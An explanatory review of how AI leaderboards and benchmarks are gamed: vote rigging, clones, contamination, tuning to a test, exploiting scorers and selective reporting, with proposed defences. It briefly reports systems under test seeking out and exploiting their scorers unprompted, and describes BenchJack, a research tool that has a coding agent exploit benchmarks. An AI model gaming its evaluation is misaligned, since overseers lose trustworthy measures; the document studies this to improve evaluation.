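In a Borda count, every voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for each candidate ranked below it. Its total is therefore the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a proof that Bradley–Terry scores put models in the same order as their total wins, provided every pair of models has the same number of votes, s. In the final fit, a model's wins equal the number that the scores predict, so

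wins of model i = s Σ 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

where the sum runs over all other models j. A higher θᵢ raises every term, so the model with more wins must have the higher score. On real leaderboards some pairs have many more votes than others, and the two orders can then differ.

Suppose users cast 100 votes on each pair of three models.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 48 to 52 |
| A against C | 80 to 20 |
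| B against C | 70 to 30 |

If only A and B are on the leaderboard, B comes first because most users prefer it to A. With C included, A comes first with 128 wins, while B has 122 and C has 50. If seven of the users who chose C over B had chosen B instead, B would have 129 wins and first place, without any change in the votes on A. Adding a second copy of C with the same results would give A another 80 wins and B another 70, increasing A's lead from 6 wins to 16.

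If users' preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, only chance could produce such results. Based on their records against C, A should beat B about 63 percent of the time. Real preferences depart from the model because each system is better at some things than others. An attacker can exploit these departures, as well as the chance differences that arise when there are few votes.

### Three attacks on the same votes

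In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks drawn from voting theory. In strategic voting, attackers cast votes to help a chosen model, including votes on other models. In strategic prompting, they choose prompts that suit the chosen model. In strategic nomination, they enter extra models that the chosen model beats more easily than its rivals do. Using just over 100,000 votes on 55 models from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the researchers took each model in turn as the target and measured how far it could rise.

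| Attack | Budget | Largest rise | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, with both outcomes calculated each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models rise more than 10 places |
| Voting, with a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 models rise more than 10 places |
| Prompting | 10,000 prompts | 15 places | Several models reach the top five |
| Nomination | 10 copies of one model | 15 places | Usually 1 to 7 places, 2.7 on average |
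| Nomination, then prompting | Both of the above | 45 places | 9 models rise more than 10 places |

The budget of 10,000 is about a tenth of the data. The combined attack does not include strategic voting. Its 45-place rise is exceptional. Among 55 models, a rise that large moves a model from 46th place or lower into the top ten.

### Votes on other models

Someone who wants to vote for a particular model first has to recognise it, because Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that simple text classifiers could recognise most of the 22 models tested with over 95 percent accuracy. Image models are even easier to recognise. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (Naseh, Suri and colleagues, 2025) identified the right model out of 19 about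 87 percent of the time, even without control over the prompt.

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target appears. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. But the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast that many votes, because with 129 models, any given model appears in fewer than 2 percent of matchups.

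An attacker can avoid most of that waste by voting on the other matchups too, as Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Those votes change the scores of the target's rivals, as the votes on B and C did in the example. In a simulation with 20,000 added votes, voting only on the target's matchups raised it by about four places on average, while voting on every matchup raised it by about ten. Voting on every matchup still raised the target by about five places when it never appeared in any of them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues later reduced the number of votes needed by about another 19 percent, from 92 to 74 on average, by using influence estimates to choose each vote.

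Fleisig and colleagues compared this kind of attack, which recalculates the scores for both possible outcomes of each matchup, with a rule that needs much less computation. The rule favours the target whenever it appears and the weaker model in every other matchup. Its largest gain was smaller, but it brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the recalculation method. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes.

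These results assume that the attacker always recognises the models. Fleisig and colleagues tested recognition separately, using prompts that other users had written. Their precision was mostly above 80 percent for openly available models but about 40 to 50 percent for proprietary ones, where guessing would give 25 percent. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues did better, probably because they trained a separate classifier for each prompt. An attacker who chooses the prompts can do the same.

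### Honest votes on chosen prompts

In strategic prompting, an attacker chooses prompts that favour a target model. If the model is unusually good at Hungarian, the attacker can write in Hungarian and vote for the better answer every time, without having to recognise any model or vote dishonestly. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each target ranked highest and added copies of existing votes in that language. Adding Hungarian votes moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and adding Croatian votes moved Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. For some models, 500 added votes were enough to change the ranking.

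The largest gains are probably overestimates. A language needed only 20 votes to qualify, and 20 votes spread over 55 models amount to less than one appearance per model. A target could seem to excel in a language because of one lucky win, which the simulation then copied hundreds of times. Consistent with this, models tended to rise further when their best language had fewer votes. A real attacker would have to collect new votes, and the luck would not repeat. But luck in languages with few votes can't explain all the gains, because the researchers found gains of up to 14 places when they grouped prompts by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge.

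The effect can also outlast the leaderboard. If researchers later reuse the prompts to test new models, the test will favour models that resemble the target.

### Clones and extra rivals

A company can also gain by entering the same model more than once. Each copy, or clone, gets its own votes, and the company benefits from whichever copy does best. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent.

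If the errors in the copies' scores are independent and roughly normal, the better of two copies scores on average 0.56 standard errors above the model's true strength, and the best of five scores 1.16 standard errors above it. Four times as many votes would halve the standard error and therefore halve this gain. Adding a copy also changes the competition every other model faces, which can help or hurt the copy's owner, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

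They then simulated clones on Arena's own leaderboards, taking the published scores of 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, a single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where pairs had more votes. These simulations assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes users perfectly, so the gains come from chance alone. The effect also seems to occur in practice. In a 2025 experiment that Hays and colleagues describe, Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of models to Arena, and one copy ranked several places above the other, although their confidence intervals overlapped. Choosing the best of many private variants before release takes advantage of chance in a similar way.

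Strategic nomination promotes a target model by adding copies of a different model, like C in the example. For each target, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the model whose copies would help it most, and added up to ten copies along with all of that model's votes. The target that gained the most rose from 19th place to fourth.

Ten copies are a much larger intervention than 10,000 votes. An average model in this data set has about 3,600 votes, so ten copies of it add about 36,000, more than a third of the original total. The attacker doesn't have to cast them, because ordinary users vote on whatever models the site offers. The simulated copies repeated every lucky result ten times, but real copies would receive new votes with new errors, so this test too probably overstates the largest gain.

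Ordinary leaderboards show milder effects of the same kind. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or leaving out one family of models, such as all the Claude models, could move another model by up to four places relative to the rest. Part of this shift came simply from the change in the number of votes. In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' basketball data, removing one team that had played in only 0.5 percent of the games changed the rank of 27 other teams, one of them by 13 places.

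### Which models are easiest to move

Models rise most easily when several others score slightly higher, because a small gain then takes them past several rivals. In Fleisig and colleagues' analysis, the number of models up to 50 points above the target was the best predictor of its rise under both strategic voting and strategic nomination. Models whose win rate varied a lot between opponents also tended to rise further. The analysis fitted 11 factors to only 55 models, so it probably overstates how predictable the gains are. But in simulations by Hays and colleagues, clones also helped most where scores were close together, and hardly at all for the very best and very worst models.

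Models with few votes are also easier to move. In Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' simulation, the last-place model needed 381 votes to rise four places, about an eighth as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed.

### Making false votes expensive

Verified accounts and rate limits make strategic voting more expensive. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who worked with Chatbot Arena on its defences, estimate the attacker's cost as

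accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

where an action is a prompt or a vote. Without any defences, almost the whole cost is the classifier, about $440. If each account could submit only 100 prompts, the 206,000 prompts in the Claude example would require 2,060 accounts. If the site also rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each one, at an estimated $2.20, or about $450,000 in total. This would be much less of an obstacle for a developer promoting its own model, who could build a hidden mark into the model's replies and would not need a classifier.

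The site can also look for one-sided voters by comparing each person's votes with the usual pattern. This catches attackers who vote at random whenever the target is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking on the other matchups. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores so that anyone who copies the published order stands out, but everyone else then sees a less accurate ranking. Attackers can also mix in normal votes. In Min and colleagues' simulation, making about 20 percent of the votes normal lowered the detection rate to 20 percent and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15 percent.

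Min and colleagues also tried discarding any vote against a model whose chance of winning, based on the scores, was above 70 percent. The attacks on all matchups still raised the target model six or seven places. Such a filter would also remove honest upsets, making strong models look stronger than they are.

### Weighting prompts and wins differently

None of these checks on voters would stop strategic prompting, because the votes are honest. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group the same weight, so that 10,000 extra Croatian prompts would not increase Croatian's influence on the ranking. They did not test this, and an attacker could exploit it by concentrating on the smallest group. If 40 languages had equal weight, each vote in a language with 20 votes would carry 0.125 percent of the total weight, 125 times as much as one of 100,000 equally weighted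 votes. The site would therefore need a minimum group size.

Hays and colleagues propose countering clones by having each company rank its own models before the votes are counted. No model can then score higher than one its owner ranked above it. A company with two identical copies has to pick the winner in advance, so the second copy gives it no extra chance. In simulations, this removed nearly all the gain from clones and usually made the overall ranking more accurate, unless the companies ranked their own models very badly. The theory covers only models that all enter at once. On a live site, a company could keep adding clones and rank each new one above the last until one scored high by luck.

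For strategic nomination, Fleisig and colleagues adapt a version of the Borda count in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Nauru uses this version in its elections, and manipulation seems to work less well there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count. On the leaderboard, the method first ranks the models by their head-to-head results, then multiplies the wins of the model in place r by

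(1 − β) + β/r

before fitting the scores. With β = 0 this is the ordinary ranking, and with β = 1 a win by the tenth-placed model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first.

| β | Average rise from nomination | Largest rise | Kendall's tau with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 places | 14 places | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 places | 10 places | 0.974 |
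| 0.75 | 2.81 places | 8 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 places | 12 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A β of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it reduces both the largest and the average gain and changes the ordinary ranking less. The method also favours the model already ahead. If the top two models split their votes evenly and β is 0.75, the leader's wins count fully and the runner-up's count 0.625, so the even record affects the fit like a 62 percent win rate for the leader. Limiting how many similar models a company can enter at once would avoid this distortion, but the site would have to decide which models are similar.

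### Larger leaderboards and live tests

The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues repeated their tests with vote totals ranging from a quarter of the original to twice the original. When they manipulated the same share of votes, the gains stayed about the same, as expected under the Bradley–Terry model. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so manipulating 10 percent would take over 500,000. Its coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the study's 100,000 votes.

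The share of added data needed to raise a model's rank also differs between leaderboards. Min and colleagues raised a model about ten places by adding little more than 1 percent to their data, which covered 129 models, so a large rise does not always require the 10 percent budget.

All the gains from manipulation in these studies come from simulations that used stored data or simulated votes. The researchers avoided changing the live rankings, so nobody has measured how well Arena's full set of defences would stop a determined attacker. Min and colleagues tested recognition on replies from the real site, using three models and four sets of 30 prompts. Their classifier identified 22 to 30 replies correctly in each set. In a note published with Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' study in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only weak evidence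 that none had occurred, because an attacker who imitates ordinary voters would be hard to notice.

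## Gaming a fixed test set

A developer who wants a higher rank on a fixed test set without building a better system has to change how the system scores on the items, because there are no votes to add or rival models to enter. The developer can do this in four ways: train the system on the test items or close copies, tune it to the benchmark's format and topics, exploit the program or model that marks the answers, or submit many versions and learn from their scores. How much each method raises the rank depends on how the benchmark combines its items.

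### What a gamed item is worth

On a pass/fail test of n items, turning one failure into a pass adds 1/n to the score. A developer whose system is L items behind a rival needs L + 1 new passes to overtake it. Gaming items at random wastes effort because the system already passes some of them. If it passes 80 percent, teaching it the answers to 50 random items produces ten new passes on average. A developer who knows which items the system fails can get the same ten passes by teaching it ten answers.

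When scores have no upper limit, one gamed item can outweigh honest gains on all the others. In the earlier ten-item example, system B could overtake A by raising a single score from 2 to 13, or by raising all ten scores by more than 50 percent. Under a harmonic mean, improving the worst items raises the overall score most. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 could have raised its SWE-fficiency score by about half by matching the expert on its worst task.

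An early case comes from computer hardware, where four computer makers and a trade newspaper founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in 1988 to give buyers a realistic measure of speed. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* describes its first suite, which had ten programs. A machine's result on each program was its speed relative to an older computer, the VAX-11/780, and the overall score, SPECmark89, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios. SPEC chose the geometric mean partly because it is relatively insensitive to variation on individual programs.

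One of the ten, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, and a single line of code took 99 percent of its running time. Several companies therefore bought or developed compilers (software that translates a program into machine instructions) designed to speed up that line. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, gives results for an IBM Powerstation 550 with a standard and an enhanced compiler. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster, raising its ratio to 729.8, but had almost no effect on eight of the ten programs. The other nine programs had ratios from about 30 to about 140.

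Making one program out of ten nine times faster multiplies the geometric mean by 9^(1/10), an increase of 25 percent. Without gaming the test, a company would have to make every program 25 percent faster to get the same increase. If all ten ratios had started equal, the arithmetic mean would have risen by 80 percent and the harmonic mean by 10 percent. The geometric mean limited the effect, but 25 percent is still a large increase from speeding up one line of code.

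Whether this was gaming is debatable. The compiler rearranged the calculation so that the processor rarely waited for memory, which is a real improvement for anyone who multiplies large matrices. But SPECmark89 would have misled a buyer who took it as a measure of how fast typical programs run.

SPEC replaced the suite in January 1992. It dropped matrix300, kept or updated the other nine programs, and added new ones, for a total of six integer and 14 floating-point programs. Its members also voted not to combine the two groups into one score, and SPEC urged companies to publish every ratio. Dixit's reasons for the change include running times that had become too short to measure well and the influence of matrix300 and a similar program on SPECmark89.

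Separate scores stopped a trick on a floating-point program from raising a machine's integer score. But each score averaged fewer programs than a combined score would have. A ninefold gain on one program would raise a geometric mean of all 20 by 12 percent. The same gain would raise the floating-point score by 17 percent or the integer score by 44 percent, depending on which score included the program. Tuning for a single program could raise the integer score more than it could have raised SPECmark89.

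### Training on the test items

A developer needs the questions and, usually, the answers to train a model on test items, and public benchmarks provide both. The presence of test items in training data is called contamination. It can be accidental, because developers collect much of their training text from the web.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models deliberate gaming of a benchmark that combines several datasets. The developer chooses which datasets to train on and how hard. In the model, enough training on a dataset puts the developer's system first on it. This assumption is plausible if the system can memorise the answers.

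How much a system gains from gaming one dataset depends on whether the benchmark averages scores or ranks. Suppose a benchmark has five datasets, and ten systems score within two points of each other on one of them. If the tenth-place system gains slightly more than two points on that dataset, its average score rises by only about 0.4 points. But it can move from tenth place to first on that dataset, which improves its average rank by 1.8 places.

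Contamination should show up as a higher score on old items than on new ones of the same kind, but a moderate amount is hard to detect this way. Suppose a system would pass 60 percent of 500 items without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 50 of them, chosen at random. Its score rises to about 64 percent. The difference between this score and its score on 500 new items has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Each set would need about 1,200 items for a 4-point gap to reach two standard errors.

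The new items may also be harder. The evaluator can check this by testing other systems on both sets, but if all of them have trained on the old items, their scores will fall too and the new set will look harder than it is. Searching the training data for the test questions is more direct, but a search for identical wording misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have access to the data. Faulty items can provide better evidence. If the answer key contains an unusual mistake and a system gives that wrong answer, it has probably seen the key.

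### Tuning a model to the benchmark

A developer can also raise a score without seeing any test item, by training on similar questions in the same format. Researchers call this training on the test task, as distinct from training on the test set. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (*Leaderboard Incentives*, ICML, 2026) point out that it is hard to detect, that benchmark rules often do not forbid it, and that it need not involve wrongdoing. One sign of it is that a model ranks much higher on one benchmark than on others that test the same ability.

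They study the incentives as a game. Each developer has a model with a fixed general ability, and the developers know each other's abilities but the evaluator does not. The evaluator first announces how it will test the models. The developers then all choose at the same time how much effort to put into benchmark-specific training. If a model finishes in place r after effort e, its developer receives

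Rᵣ − c(e)

where Rᵣ is the reward for place r and c(e) is the cost of the effort. The proofs assume that an abler model scores higher for the same effort, that extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains, and that a weaker model does not find it easier to close the gap at higher scores.

The question is whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer can improve on by changing only its own. If there is one, no developer does any benchmark-specific training and the models rank by ability. But this equilibrium exists only if, for every place r below first,

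c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

where eᵣ is the effort that the model in place r needs to overtake the one just above it when nobody else makes any effort.

Suppose A is more capable than B, first place is worth 100 more than second, and B can overtake A by training for the benchmark, which takes effort worth 10. B therefore trains, and A retakes the lead with some training of its own. B's training now gains it nothing, so B stops. A no longer needs its training and stops too. B then has a reason to start again, so no pair of choices is stable.

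The abstract claims that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem assumes that at least one place in the ranking is worth more than the effort needed to gain it. That seems likely where first place brings publicity and customers, although the paper does not measure these rewards. The theorem also does not cover strategies in which developers choose their effort at random.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt study a remedy called tune-before-test, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. The evaluator trains every submitted model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Because extra training brings diminishing gains, a developer who has already trained for the benchmark loses most of the advantage, and overtaking the next model takes much more work.

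They tested this on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, using Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, with size standing in for ability. Without common tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would be enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, it would take 384,668. That number comes from extending curves fitted to the results far beyond the common tuning, to about three million further examples. When a score is close to its limit, a small error in the curve can change the required number of steps enormously, so the figure is better read as "a great many" than as a precise estimate. The test also covered only one family of models, whose earlier training was probably similar, and models from developers with very different training methods could give different results.

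Tune-before-test also has drawbacks. The evaluator has to pay for the training, and the final score partly measures how well a model adapts rather than what it could do before training. Many LLM benchmarks supply only test items, so somebody would have to write training examples. The developer of a proprietary model would have to let the evaluator train it. Tuning every model on the same data would probably not remove memorised answers, so it does little against contamination.

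### Weighting items for the effort they attract

Developers' effort also depends on the items' weights. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) ask which weights would direct that effort to where it does the most good. They use a principal–agent model, a standard economic model in which one party sets a reward and another decides how to work for it. Here, the benchmark's designer chooses the weights, and a single developer then divides its effort between activities such as pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) and later fine-tuning.

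The basic version assumes that scores rise in proportion to effort, that costs rise with its square, and that the developer dislikes uncertain results. For a benchmark with one item and one activity, the best weight is

v = wx / (x + rs)

where w is the value to society of a higher score on the item, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the variance of the result, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. With w = r = 1, an item with x = 4 and s = 1 gets a weight of 0.8. One with x = 1 and s = 4 gets 0.2, because it is harder to improve and a developer could easily work on it for nothing. With many items, the rule becomes

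v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

where v and w are now lists with one entry per item, M records how easily the items improve, separately and together, and Σ is the covariance of the noise.

This rule can make gaming worse if the designer sets w to the importance of a topic. For a given w, the rule puts more weight on items that are easier to improve, and those may be the items on which a developer gains most by practising the format. In the model, every expected point gained on an item has the same value, however the developer gained it. The designer therefore has to base w on an estimate of what society gains when the item's score rises. That gain could be close to zero for a badly designed question, even on an important topic.

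Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients separately for items from OLMES, a collection of standard tests for language models, but did not calculate the best weights for a real benchmark. For the value to society, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. They compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with different amounts of training to estimate how easily each item improves, and used repeated training runs of a 410-million-parameter model to estimate the noise.

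Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve 50 percent of the items. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35 percent and pretraining for 14 percent. The pretraining items cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as the fine-tuning items. A plain average gives every item the same weight, so it rewards developers for concentrating on the items that respond to fine-tuning. The costs could be very different for today's leading models, which are far larger.

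The value estimates are more open to dispute. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items did worse on the workers' preferences than at least one general-knowledge item. Those preferences leave out the interests of scientists, students and everyone else outside the survey, and the estimates rely on an LLM to match each item to the work activities it represents.

### Exploiting the scorer

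A developer can get a high score by fooling the scorer, even if the system can't answer the questions. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues showed that a program that gave the same answer to every question could achieve high win rates when LLMs were the judges. This kind of attack is much more effective than memorising answers, because one flaw in the scorer can affect every item at once.

The same problem exists in benchmarks where agents write code or operate a computer, even when ordinary software marks the results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for flaws and construct an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a system being tested. BenchJack's exploits achieved nearly perfect scores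 on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes different types of task, they still succeeded on one whole group of tasks.

| Main flaw | Benchmarks (number of tasks) |
|---|---|
| The scorer trusts output that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified (500), OSWorld (369) |
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | Terminal-Bench (89), SkillsBench (88) |
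| Both of these | SWE-bench Pro (731), FrontierSWE (17) |
| The agent can reach the answers, and the scoring logic has gaps | MLE-Bench (75) |
| The agent can reach the answers, and the scorer's text matching is weak | WebArena (812) |
| The scorer runs or interprets material from the agent | NetArena (5,030), AgentBench (903) |

The audit found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because one flaw that affects all 500 tasks helps someone gaming the benchmark more than a hundred flaws that affect one task each.

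These results show how high a system could score by cheating, but not how much cheating is in the published scores. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the software's stored history. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61 percent, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying. Systems under test have also looked for how they are scored and exploited what they found, without being told to.

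An evaluator can find such cases by reading the logs of what the system did, but long logs take a lot of work to check. The evaluator can also include a few tasks with no valid solution. A pass on one of them is a sign that the system has fooled the scorer.

Repairing a scorer is harder than finding its flaws. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Designers would have to separate the agent from the scorer where both run in the same place, because a patch there usually blocks one exploit but leaves others.

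Three rounds of repairs brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10 percent on the four benchmarks that improved most. The share fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, but this means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. The coding agent Claude Code powered both the attacks and the repairs, so it may have overlooked the same flaws in both roles.

### Learning from repeated submissions

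On some leaderboards, anyone can submit answers, receive a score and try again. A developer can learn about a hidden answer key from the scores alone. If the scores are exact, the developer can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the new answer is better. On a test of n yes/no questions, n + 1 submissions are enough to reveal the whole key.

Random guesses work faster if the developer only needs a good score. Suppose that a developer submits k sets of random answers, reverses every set that scores below half, and then takes the majority answer to each question. Each set is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The expected score is about

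Φ(0.8√(k/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 questions, 100 submissions give a score of about 60 percent, and 400 give about 69 percent. The final answers contain no knowledge of the subject, and the same method of guessing would score 50 percent on new questions.

Most developers do something milder, which is to keep only the changes that raise the score. This gradually fits the system to the quirks of the test set. Machine-learning competitions often guard against this by using one set of items for the public leaderboard and a separate one for the final result, as *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes. The separate set protects the final result, but developers can still overfit to the public leaderboard. A large drop from the public score to the final score is the usual sign of overfitting.

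In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed a rule called the Ladder for the public ranking. The evaluator chooses a step size, η. If a new submission beats the developer's last published score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it keeps showing the old score. Changing one answer at a time no longer reveals anything, because one item changes the score by much less than η.

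The rule limits how much a developer can learn from the published score. The score can only rise, and at most 1/η times, so even a long series of submissions can produce only a limited number of feedback sequences. Because a developer with a fixed strategy chooses each submission based on the feedback so far, the number of different systems they could submit is also limited. If the test set is large enough to measure all of these systems accurately, no strategy can move the published score far from the true score.

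For k submissions, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly in proportion to

(log k / n)^(1/3)

If the developer had fixed all the submissions in advance, the exponent would be 1/2. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many items with the Ladder, rather than four times as many. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* also finds that the number of items has to grow with the cube of the precision, and concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable.

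The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. By the counting argument above, if a step is 10 points, a leaderboard that accepts 1,000 submissions needs roughly 3,000 items to keep the published score within two steps of the true score with 95 percent confidence. If a step is 1 point, it needs about 1.7 million. Leads between top models are often a point or less, so a Ladder that could guarantee their order would need far more items than any benchmark discussed so far. The calculation covers the worst possible strategy, and a smaller test may be enough against developers who are not trying to extract the answer key. Limiting the number of submissions is a simpler protection if developers cannot open extra accounts.

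### The cost of hidden and refreshed items

Keeping the items secret makes it much harder to train on them, but outsiders then cannot check for wrong answers or a faulty scorer. They have to trust whoever holds the test, which is difficult if that organisation receives money from one of the developers. Using the test can also expose the items, because an evaluator usually tests a proprietary model by sending the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep them and work out the answers. Even if the items stay secret, a few published sample questions are enough for a developer to tune a model to the test's format and topics.

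Replacing the items regularly limits the damage from a leak, because a developer's memorised answers soon become useless. The main drawback is the work of writing and checking new items. For SPEC, engineers from 10 to 15 companies met for five or six days at a time to get candidate programs running on all their machines. A program then needed a two-thirds vote of the steering committee, 30 to 60 days of further testing by the members, and a final vote. Members could use this process to favour programs that suited their own machines, though their rivals had a reason to object.

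Refreshing also makes old and new scores harder to compare. If two equally good later agents on SWE-bench Verified attempted different sets of 500 equally hard tasks instead of the same set, the standard deviation of the chance difference between their scores would rise from about 2 points to about 3. Any difference in difficulty between the sets would add to that. The evaluator can avoid this by running the older systems on the new items, but has to pay for those runs at every refresh, and some of the systems may no longer be available.

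## How reporting choices change a rank

A company can rise in a ranking without changing its model or the test, by choosing which results to publish. For example, it can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. If the versions are equally good, luck inflates the best score, as it does with the best of several clones. On average, the best score is 0.56 standard deviations above the true value with two versions, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with 50.

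Clones all appear on the leaderboard, but when a company tests versions privately and publishes only the best score, readers don't know how many versions it left out. The published confidence interval doesn't correct for this selection, because the usual formula assumes a single test. With ten equally good versions, a 95 percent interval around the best score misses the true value 22 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

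### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena. They combined records of about two million matchups, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 matchups from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten to Google. On the separate leaderboard for image models, they found 16 more from Meta.

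A model's replies about its own origin are imperfect evidence. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and some of the attributions to Meta rest on one or two replies. But many others rest on dozens of consistent replies, so a few mistakes would not change the overall finding much. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* refers to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained.

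The researchers used a simulation to estimate the possible gain from keeping the best of N variants. They drew the variants' true scores from a normal distribution around 1,200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while an appendix gives 50 points from 20. The 100-point gain implies that the true scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the 50-point gain implies about 27.

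The organisation behind the leaderboard, then called LMArena, objected that this spread was arbitrary. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

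The two effects are easy to separate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, s the standard error of each measured score, and m the multiplier for N variants (0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and so on). Publishing the highest measured score gains the company, on average,

m√(σ² + s²)

compared with publishing a variant chosen at random. A share s²/(σ² + s²) of this gain is luck, and the rest is a real advantage of the chosen variant. With 3,000 votes, Singh and colleagues calculate that s is about 6.3 points. They use σ = 20 as an example of variants that really differ. The table applies the formula to both cases.

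| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Different variants: real gain | Different variants: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 7 points | 22 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 43 points | 4 points |

These values are lower than those in the study's appendix because the appendix approximates m as √(2 ln N), which is about 40 percent too high for ten variants.

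LMArena is therefore right that luck contributes little once each variant has thousands of votes, but Singh and colleagues are right that the larger part of the gain doesn't disappear with more votes. If σ is 20, voters really do prefer the best of 27 variants to a typical one by about 38 points, which may help someone choosing a chatbot. But the ranking could mislead someone comparing companies, because a rival that tested only one variant could make equally good models and still rank lower. Nobody outside the companies knows the true σ, and a variant that Arena's voters prefer may not be better at other work.

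The live test with identical copies, which Hays and colleagues cite, used a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and LMArena pointed out that the intervals were about ±27 and ±20. With intervals that wide, identical models would differ by about 14 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. The result supports both sides, because the difference was noise and a company allowed to choose would have published the 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

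Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The two sides disagree about who had access to private testing, though both accounts could be true. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider could submit variants, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew they could submit several.

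### Unequal sampling and Arena's later rules

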